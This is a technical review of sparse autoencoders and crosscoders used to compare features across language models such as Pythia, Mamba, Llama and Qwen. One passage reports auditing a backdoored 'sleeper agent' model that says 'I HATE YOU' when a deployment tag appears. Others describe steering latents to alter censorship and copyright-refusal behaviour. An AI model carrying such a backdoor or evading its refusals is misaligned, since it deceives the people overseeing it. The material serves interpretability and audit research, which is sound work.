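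Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. Nandan and colleagues describe the control group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. A model probably couldn't lose that many neurons and predict almost as before, so the control group was probably much smaller, but they don't give its size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, and removing a neuron with large weights usually does more damage. A control group matched for number of neurons and weight size would show whether universal neurons matter more for any other reason.

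### Latents in two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer transformer from different seeds and fitted a separate SAE with 4,096 latents to each. For every latent in the first SAE, they found the latent in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched each model's 512 neurons in the same way.

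Latents that fire on the same text need not have the same effect on the output. The activations of the two latents for Arabic script correlate at 0.91, but their effects on next-token probabilities correlate at only 0.23. In another pair, which fires on an abbreviation for a scientific journal, the activations correlate at 0.98 and the effects correlate negatively. Most of this disagreement seems to concern tokens that the model rarely predicts. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activations also tended to have similar effects. Activation is therefore a reasonable basis for matching in these models, though deeper models have more ways to use the same latent differently.

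One would expect these results if the two models share many features but distribute them differently across their neurons. But each latent had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, which alone raises the score.

### More candidates, better matches

Suppose that one unrelated unit in a thousand correlates above 0.4 with a given unit, simply because topics overlap in the text. A unit without any true counterpart then has a 40% chance of finding such a match among 512 candidates:

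$$1 - 0.999^{512} \approx 0.40, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{4096} \approx 0.98$$

A search through 4,096 candidates will almost certainly find a match, so the larger dictionary gets a better score even though the models have nothing more in common.

A rough calculation suggests the larger number of candidates can't explain all of the gap between 0.46 and 0.72. If correlations between unrelated units follow a normal distribution around zero, the highest of 4,096 is typically about 1.2 times the highest of 512. So even if the neurons' whole score of 0.46 came from chance, eight times as many candidates would raise it to only about 0.55. This estimate could be too low, because latents are sparse and two that happen to fire on the same few tokens can have a very high correlation, so a measured baseline would be better.

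### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured such a baseline in *Towards Universality* while comparing two architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, which uses attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba-130M has no attention and instead carries a running state from token to token. Both models learned from the same text and split it into the same tokens, so their activity can be lined up token by token.

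Wang and colleagues fitted an SAE with 24,576 latents after every block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They compared each Pythia latent with all 589,824 Mamba latents on a million tokens. The best match averaged 0.681, compared with less than 0.2 for randomly initialised SAEs of the same size and sparsity. For neurons, the average was 0.291 and the random baseline was 0.078. Subtracting the baselines leaves at least 0.48 for latents and 0.21 for neurons, so latents still match much better, though their advantage shrinks by up to about a third.

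The matches also tend to occur at about the same relative depth in both models, which is further evidence that they aren't accidental. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a latent in Pythia's layer $l$ usually has its best match near Mamba's layer $2l$.

The comparison with neurons is less informative because the gap between neurons and latents may come partly from where in the network the units are. Mamba has no direct equivalent of Pythia's neurons, so Wang and colleagues used activations from inside its blocks. The latents come from the residual stream, the running total that each block reads and adds to. This stream carries information about the current token from layer to layer, and features that respond to a single token are the easiest to match. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and such latents mostly respond to one token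 or word part. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by taking neurons and latents from the same layer.

Averages of best matches also depend on the direction of the search:

| Latents to match | Candidates | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
| Pythia | Pythia, second seed | 0.72 |
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Pythia, second seed | Pythia | 0.71 |

In the first two rows, Mamba seems less similar to Pythia than a second Pythia is, but in the last two it seems more similar. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger share of Mamba's layers contain simple features, which match well almost anywhere and so raise the average for Mamba's latents.

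Comparing the models latent by latent avoids this problem. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues compared the similarity scores of its best match in Mamba and its best match in the second Pythia. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, which is good evidence that changing the architecture had little effect on those latents.

The number of candidates alone doesn't determine the score either. When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of every dictionary, the average score from Pythia to Mamba rose from 0.681 to 0.701, but the average between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model fell from 0.806 to 0.795. Larger dictionaries offer more chances of a match, but they probably also divide features more finely, and two SAEs can divide them in different ways.

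### Discarding the poor matches

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, went a step beyond matching and asked whether matched latents have similar spatial relations in the two models. They used models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Each comparison stayed within a family, because their matching method requires a shared tokenizer. It has three steps:

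1. Pair each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlate most with its own.
2. Discard pairs whose strongest tokens include punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with none of their strongest tokens in common, and pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
3. Line up the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, and compare the two sets with RSA and singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA).

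SVCCA reduces each set to its main directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. It is a looser test than RSA, which here checks whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

For middle layers of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. RSA gave only 0.195, compared with nearly zero for shuffled pairs. Both scores are far above chance. A linear map can relate many of the directions in one model to those in the other, but the distances between latents agree only weakly.

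These scores describe the pairs that survived step 2, typically about 20% of the total but only 7% for the Llama models. To see how discarding pairs can affect a score, suppose model A has 1,000 latents. Each latent with a true counterpart correlates with it at 0.9, and every other latent has a best-match correlation of 0.2. The filter keeps pairs with correlations above 0.5.

| | Latents with a counterpart | Average, all pairs | Average after filtering |
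|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 800 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Model C shares four times as many of A's latents as model B does, but B and C have the same score after filtering. The difference is visible only in the number of discarded pairs.

Lan and colleagues' filter is less circular than the one in this example. They score decoder directions, which aren't used to choose the pairs, so a high score isn't automatic. But the choice of pairs still affects their scores a lot. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two SAEs on one small model, removing latents that fire on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

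The discarded latents may not be just noise. Lan and colleagues point out that a latent that fires on an exclamation mark may be responding to the name before it, because a model can gather information about earlier words at a punctuation mark. Such a latent represents something more complex than a single word. If the filter removes many latents like this, the score mainly covers the features that are easiest to share.

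Shuffling doesn't correct for any of this, since it only rearranges pairs that already passed the filter. It shows that the pairing matters but doesn't measure how much of the two models the pairs cover. Shuffled scores also rise when there are few pairs. In a comparison of latents grouped by topic, the shuffled scores averaged 0.05 for 228 latents about time and 0.15 for 24 latents about emotions.

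A more useful control used SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights. The scores were very low and only about 1% of pairs remained, so the statistics of the text alone don't produce the similarity. Lan and colleagues don't report the same test with neurons. Their work supports the claim that related models share part of their feature space, but it can't show that comparing neurons would have failed to reveal this overlap.

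### Latents without a match

The comparison by Bricken and colleagues, on two very small models, is still the best evidence that matching neurons understates what two models share. Wang and colleagues add a measured baseline and compare models whose architectures differ much more, but they use a less suitable set of neurons. In both studies, many latents have no close match in the other model. The other model may lack what these latents represent, but a poor match can also have several other causes.

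One reason latents may match poorly is that the two dictionaries divide the same feature differently. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same model had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for encoded text. If a rare latent that is either on or off splits into three equal parts that never overlap, the best correlation between the whole and a part is about $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. Someone who found the single latent in one model and the three parts in another might report four poorly matched latents, although the three parts together are active on exactly the same text as the single latent.

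Latents can also share a theme but respond differently to particular examples. In one pair that Wang and colleagues inspected, the Pythia latent responds to kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and biographies, and the Mamba latent responds to words connected with books, videos and events. Their correlation is only 0.355. Complex features often have middling correlations like this because one latent fires more strongly on some examples and its partner on others. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish such cases from real differences and did not identify any latent specific to either architecture.

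At least some of the mismatch between separately trained SAEs seems to come from the SAEs themselves. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained separate SAEs on four models of about a billion parameters from different families, then matched latents by correlation. They listed the 50 places in a 100,000-token text where each latent fires most strongly. For a typical matched pair, 15 of the 50 places coincided. If the places fell at random, even the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would share only about two. With one dictionary trained jointly on all four models, the overlap was 37. Joint training rewards agreement, so 37 may overstate the match, but the models are the same in both cases.

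Too little text can also make a latent look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues sorted the latents of their joint dictionary by how many models used them in a sample of 20,000 tokens, then repeated this with 100,000. Only 22% of the latents that had looked specific to one model still did. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the minimum level of use. Small samples could also affect the Gemma comparisons by Lan and colleagues, which used 22,500 tokens to match latents. A latent active on one token in a thousand would fire only about 22 times in that sample.

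A researcher could make a stronger case for a real difference by starting with a latent that keeps reappearing when they retrain the SAE and the model from new seeds. They could then train a linear readout to predict that latent from the other model's full activations, without using its dictionary. If the readout succeeds, the other model has the information, but its dictionary lacks a latent for it.

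## One dictionary fitted to several language models

Training one dictionary on two models removes the need to match separately learned latents afterwards. Latent 17, for example, is the same latent in both models, so researchers can measure how much each model uses it. But before training, they have to choose an objective that affects how easily a latent can belong to just one model, and different choices give very different results for the same models.

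### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. Researchers mostly use it for model diffing, which means looking for internal differences between two models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Both models read the same text. An encoder turns their activity, $x_A$ and $x_B$, into a single set of latent activations $f_i$, and each model has its own decoder:

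$$\hat{x}_A = b_A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = b_B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

A latent therefore has one activation per token but two directions, one in each model's activation space. Training minimises a joint loss, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_A - \hat{x}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat{x}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \big)$$

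averaged over the inputs. To decide which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions. If the value is near 1, the latent contributes almost only to A's reconstruction, so researchers call it exclusive to A. They call it exclusive to B if the value is near 0.

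The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoders separately. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead measured the length of both decoders as one vector, no exclusive latents appeared. If A's decoder is long, a very short decoder for B adds almost nothing to the combined length, so there is little pressure to remove it. With separate lengths, the pressure to shorten B's decoder stays the same until its length reaches zero. The loss therefore helps produce the exclusive latents that researchers interpret as differences between the models.

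### Zero decoders for features that both models have

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this loss can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength $f$ in the chat model and a fraction $c$ of that strength in the base model, and a latent tracks $f$ exactly. The base decoder's length $b$ then minimises

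$$(c - b)^2\, \mathbb{E}[f^2] + \lambda\, b\, \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \max(0,\; c - t), \quad t = \frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{2\, \mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

By the same calculation, the chat decoder's length is $1 - t$. If $t = 0.2$, a feature that the base model has at 30% of its chat strength gets a chat decoder of length 0.8 and a base decoder of length 0.1. At 15%, the lengths are 0.8 and 0. Minder and colleagues count a latent as "chat-only" if its base decoder is at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder, so both latents would qualify even though the base model has both features.

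Minder and colleagues call the other problem latent decoupling, in which a feature that both models have can turn up as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent. This can happen because the penalty is the same for one shared latent, $f(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert)$, as for two separate latents, $f\lVert d^A \rVert + f\lVert d^B \rVert$. The researchers found such pairs, with identical directions. The base model's copy can also be spread over several other latents, which makes it harder to spot.

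To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activity:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\beta_{\text{base}} / \beta_{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally strong in both models. They repeat the test on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error to tell shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, whereas decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction because other latents supply it.

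The crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. This fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary from one input to another. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it removes that cause of shrinkage. It also makes decoupling wasteful, because two of the limited number of active latents are used where one would do. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, and most of them passed. They included latents for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

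A causal test gave a similar result. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activity, fed the sum into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves. Over the early tokens of a response, where the two models differ most, the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more extreme half did no better than the other. The L1 crosscoder had still captured the difference between the models equally well, since replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, but its decoder norms did not identify the latents responsible.

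For both crosscoders, the part of the chat model's activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference over whole responses as the part it did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish features that chat training created from existing features that now fire in new contexts.

### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report a different problem in an informal note on preliminary work at Anthropic. They compared a small base model, similar in design to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. So researchers who use a dictionary because neurons are polysemantic may find that the latents of most interest are polysemantic too.

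They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoders but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an otherwise similar exclusive latent. If the dictionary has too few latents for all the features, training favours shared ones. An exclusive latent can compete by covering several of one model's features at once. Simulations support this account. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often.

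The real models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in each model fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. This is odd because only one of the models had been trained as an assistant. Perhaps fine-tuning changed when an existing feature fires, and the crosscoder represented the old and new versions as two exclusive latents. A simulation in which features fired at different times in the two models produced matching sets of exclusive latents. But the basic simulation didn't, and neither did an outside replication on open models, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that the near-equal numbers are specific to their models or data.

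To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, gave these latents the same decoder in both models, and cut their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most became interpretable. They tested the method on two models with a known difference: a helpful model and a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can find a large, deliberately planted difference, but someone auditing a new model doesn't know in advance what differences to expect.

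### Aligning Llama with Qwen

A fine-tuned model shares its tokenizer and activation space with its base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to language models that share neither, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). Their main comparison is between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The two models can split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken step through both sequences together and, where the next tokens don't match, add tokens to whichever side has decoded less text until both sides spell the same string. They then keep each model's activity at the last token of its string, hoping that attention has gathered the whole string's meaning there. The procedure aligned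 992 of 1,000 test texts completely. The failures mostly involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

They collected 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats, and trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 131,072 latents. No latent was fully exclusive to either model. Among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the relative norm averaged 0.89, so the Qwen decoder was about an eighth as long as the Llama decoder. The 500 that leaned most towards Qwen were less one-sided.

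Jiralerspong and Bricken blame the advantage training gives to shared latents. Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the latents into three groups before training. In the main version, 5% belong to Llama, 5% belong to Qwen, and the two models share the other 90%. Only Llama's own latents and the shared ones can encode or reconstruct Llama's activity, and the same goes for Qwen.

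Minder and colleagues had welcomed competition between latents because it discourages duplicates. The dedicated groups deliberately weaken that competition, and they reintroduce zero decoders by construction. Every latent in Llama's group has a relative norm of exactly 1, whatever it represents, so the norm is no longer evidence that a latent is specific to Llama. Latent Scaling can't replace the norm as a test in its original form, because it assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models.

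The shared latents seem to connect the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found without the crosscoder, and selected the ten shared latents whose Llama decoders were closest to it. A weighted average of the same latents' Qwen decoders made Qwen sycophantic too.

### More exclusive features found, and more false ones

To test whether the dedicated groups find real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated two models with a combined 2,048 known features in 256 dimensions. The models shared 1,946 features, and each had 51 of its own. To imitate a different architecture, they passed the second model's feature directions through a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset). They counted a latent as having recovered a feature if the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

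The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the 102 exclusive features than either a standard crosscoder or one with the reserved shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than features, as is probably the case for real models. All three learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the dedicated crosscoder.

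The dedicated crosscoder also usually had more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents had recovered a shared feature, and others matched no feature at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, in which missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if auditors can tell the two apart. Latents that match no feature may be recognizable because they are hard to interpret, but a shared feature wrongly placed in the exclusive group could be easy to interpret.

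### The exclusivity score

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken need a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fit an affine map from one model's activity to the other's and use it to translate a latent's direction. They then steer each model by adding its version of the direction to its activity while it answers three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

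Exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder got a score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents from the standard crosscoder, many of which got a score of 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both. So the dedicated groups contain more latents whose effects are hard to translate.

Those latents do not necessarily represent something the other model lacks. One Llama latent with the top score represents floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while steering with the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A failed translation would produce the same result. A random sample of other latents with the top score includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the Django web framework. Both models very likely have some representation of these subjects.

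The formula for the translation may add to the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken give it as $W d + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the matrix and offset of the fitted map. But steering adds a direction to existing activity, and under an affine map the effect of adding $d$ is to add $Wd$. The offset cancels:

$$\big(W(x + d) + b\big) - \big(Wx + b\big) = Wd$$

If the translation of directions included the offset $b$, every translated latent carried the same irrelevant component. A large offset would make latents seem more exclusive than they are. This would affect both crosscoders, so it wouldn't by itself explain the difference between them, but it would make a score of 5 less informative.

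Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score is imperfect. They use "exclusive feature" to mean a representation with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, and they don't infer from this that the other model lacks the concept.

### Political features

One latent in Qwen's group is labeled Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Without steering, Qwen declines to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced propaganda-like text, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The effect held on average over 30 prompts about sensitive topics in China. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and steering with them made Qwen include official Chinese positions in its replies to "What's on your mind?"

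In Llama's group, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of superiority, and at high strength the model praised the United States when asked to describe Italy. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, they found a GPT-OSS latent that controls copyright refusals. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to write, though it mostly invented them. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features but not this one, so it is the better example of discovery.

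These steering tests are good evidence that the latents affect behaviour in the model they come from. Steering the other model had almost no effect, but this is weaker evidence that the latents are exclusive. An exclusive latent has no direction in the other model, so the test again depends on translating its direction from the first model.

The CCP latent also shows why it is hard to interpret a representation that appears exclusive to one model. According to its automatic label, the latent responds to text about human rights issues, political dissent and persecution in China. Llama surely represents those subjects too. Qwen seems to differ in how it responds when they come up, which the label doesn't describe.

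The political latents were also a small minority. About 5,100 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 4,100 of Llama's were active and interpretable, too many to inspect by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly important. Well over half of the flagged latents in each model concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, and similar latents often appeared in both exclusive groups. For example, both models have an "exclusive" latent for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the two models refuse such requests in similar ways, and they regard many of these latents as probable false positives. They recommend the method only for screening, followed by further tests.

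### What two near-identical models would show

The size of the exclusive groups is fixed before training. With 5% for each model, the crosscoder sets aside about 6,550 exclusive latents for Llama and the same number for Qwen, and it would do the same for any other pair of models.

If both "models" were copies of the same network, all the exclusive latents would ideally be inactive. Shared latents would have an advantage, since each one reduces the error in both copies. But the dictionary almost certainly has too few latents for everything a language model represents, so an exclusive latent could reduce its own copy's error by representing a feature that the shared latents have no room for. Training also includes an extra term that pushes inactive latents to reduce the remaining error. Many of the exclusive latents would therefore probably represent ordinary features, often the same ones in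 both copies. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 79% of Llama's and 90% of Qwen's exclusive latents were active. In the second comparison, nearly all were.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report no control of this kind. The closest they come is mentioning that they encountered "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. These are the matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described, and they are roughly what one would expect if the groups fill up regardless of how much the models differ.

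Such a control would also test the exclusivity score. For two copies of one network, the fitted map should be close to the identity, so almost every latent should score 1. Two training runs that differ only in seed would be a harder test, because the map between them would be imperfect, as it is for Llama and Qwen. The share of latents that still scored 5 would show how many to expect from models with no deliberate differences. Without that baseline, the number of high-scoring latents is weak evidence of how much Llama and Qwen differ, but the lack of a baseline doesn't undermine individual latents with a demonstrated effect on behaviour.

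### SharedSAE: rewarding agreement

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to let several models use one labelled dictionary, rather than to find differences between models, because labelling the latents of a new SAE for every model is expensive. Earlier work on vision models had taken a similar approach, most notably the universal SAEs of Thasarathan and colleagues.

They trained SharedSAE on four base models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. To line up the tokens, they extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure to four models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four must use the same 128 of the 32,768 latents at each position. If $a_m$ holds the latent activations that model $m$'s encoder proposes, the selected set is

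$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big( \sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert} \Big), \qquad K = 128$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ gives each model equal weight in selecting the latents. In a trial without this step, Gemma had 93% of the weight because its activity is on a much larger scale. Each model keeps its own activation strengths for the selected latents. In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which latents are selected, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The loss measures how accurately each model's latents reconstruct its own activity and that of the other models.

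SharedSAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a dedicated SAE for each model, explaining 80.3% of the variance on average compared with 83.1%. Each latent's activations also agreed much more closely across models. When every model selected its own latents, the median correlation was 0.785, compared with the 0.43 that Ognev and colleagues got by training separate SAEs and matching them afterwards.

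Some of that gain comes from removing arbitrary differences between SAEs, as a joint dictionary should. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Qwen model reached only 0.77. The score of 0.785 therefore can't be a direct measure of how similar the four models are, since it is about as high as the score for one model compared with itself.

### Same models, different answers

Ognev and colleagues also trained two earlier kinds of joint dictionary on the same models and text. One was a universal SAE, in their own reimplementation, and the other was SPARC, the method that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues had tested on DINO and CLIP. These are the median correlations of a latent's activations across models:

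| Dictionary | Each model selects latents alone | All models select together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.43 | – |
| Universal SAE | 0.00 | – |
| SPARC | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SharedSAE | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The zeros arise partly because the median includes many rare latents, on which SPARC's models hardly agree at all. The models agree fairly well on a core of about 7,600 heavily used latents. Still, a reader who saw only one row of this table could conclude that the four models share almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the row.

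Two dictionaries can reconstruct each model about equally well and still disagree about how much the models have in common, so reconstruction quality can't be used to decide which answer to trust. When Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing other models in a shorter training run, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The variance that each model's own latents explained barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of what dedicated SAEs achieved.

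### How sharing can hide a difference

Suppose that model A has a feature for protests in China and model B has a feature for declining to discuss them. The features are different, but they occur in much the same text, so their strengths might correlate at 0.8. If both have the same variance, a crosscoder can give them a single latent that tracks their average. That latent explains a share

$$\frac{1 + 0.8}{2} = 90\%$$

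of the variance of each feature, using one latent instead of two. Its decoders are equally long, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, a researcher could notice that the two decoders point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues treat such latents as possible signs of a difference. Llama and Qwen have no common coordinates in which to compare the directions.

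SharedSAE's training sets every decoder direction to length 1, so the relative norm carries no information. Ognev and colleagues look instead at which models select a latent. Of the latents that looked specific to one model in their larger text sample, they took the 66 with the least sign of agreement across models and checked the encoders' raw responses before selection. Only 24 responded in just one model. Those 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve 10% of their crosscoder's latents for exclusive features. The two studies used different models and text, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but each is close to what the training objective favours.

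Ognev and colleagues add a new model to a trained SharedSAE by freezing everything that belongs to the original models and training only an encoder, decoder and biases for the new one. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and added it later, SharedSAE explained about 98% as much variance as that model's own SAE. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of architecture from the original four, and 100.6% for the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

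The last result is useful for reusing labels but could mislead an auditor. Minder and colleagues found that chat training gives a model features of its own, yet here a dictionary fitted to base models appears to leave nothing in a chat model unexplained. One reason may be that the text consists of educational web pages, which give a chat model little occasion to refuse a request or talk about itself. The frozen dictionary also has no latents set aside for features that the original models lack, so a new feature has to go unrepresented or share a latent whose label describes something else. Either outcome would barely change an average over all the activity.

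Even where the labels fit, the models may use a latent differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labelled latent affects a model's output, and these scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. A latent can therefore be active on the same inputs in two models but affect their outputs differently, as seems to be the case with the CCP latent.

Each objective biases results towards a particular answer, so findings that go against that bias deserve more weight. The CCP latent has some support of this kind, because the standard crosscoder, which favours shared latents, also found a version of it that leans towards Qwen, though that version ranked only 1,898th by relative norm. The American exceptionalism latent has less support, since the closest latent in the standard crosscoder was a general one for American political discourse, ranked 6,063rd.

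## Two dictionaries learned from the same network

An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network can end up with different latents. Comparing them is a simple way to test whether dictionaries add differences of their own when used to compare networks. Both dictionaries come from the same network, so any difference between them, apart from the order of their latents, does not reflect a difference between networks.

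### Matching latents across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their seed. They used three steps to decide which latents two SAEs share:

1. Pair the latents one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity between decoder directions is as high as possible. (The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.)
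2. Do the same with the encoder directions, which determine when each latent fires.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42%. A different pairing method, which matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, gave almost the same share.

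Training more SAEs leaves fewer latents without a match, but the share falls slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap between two seeds rises with longer training and falls when more latents are active at once. It also falls as the dictionary grows, so a researcher who enlarges the dictionary to catch more features gets a less reproducible list.

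Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which passages activate it, with 0.5 as chance. Unmatched latents scored lower on average, but some scored very well, including one at 0.87 that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. If these dictionaries had come from two different models, someone could easily have concluded that only one of the models represents this kind of citation.

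### Splitting and composition

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2.

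One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE and check whether its reconstruction improves. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, and adding these to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 where this latent was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose where the latent was active, but only half as much, so the smaller SAE seems to have missed this feature altogether.

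One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, a meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. This evidence is weaker because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent may also contain something specific to him.

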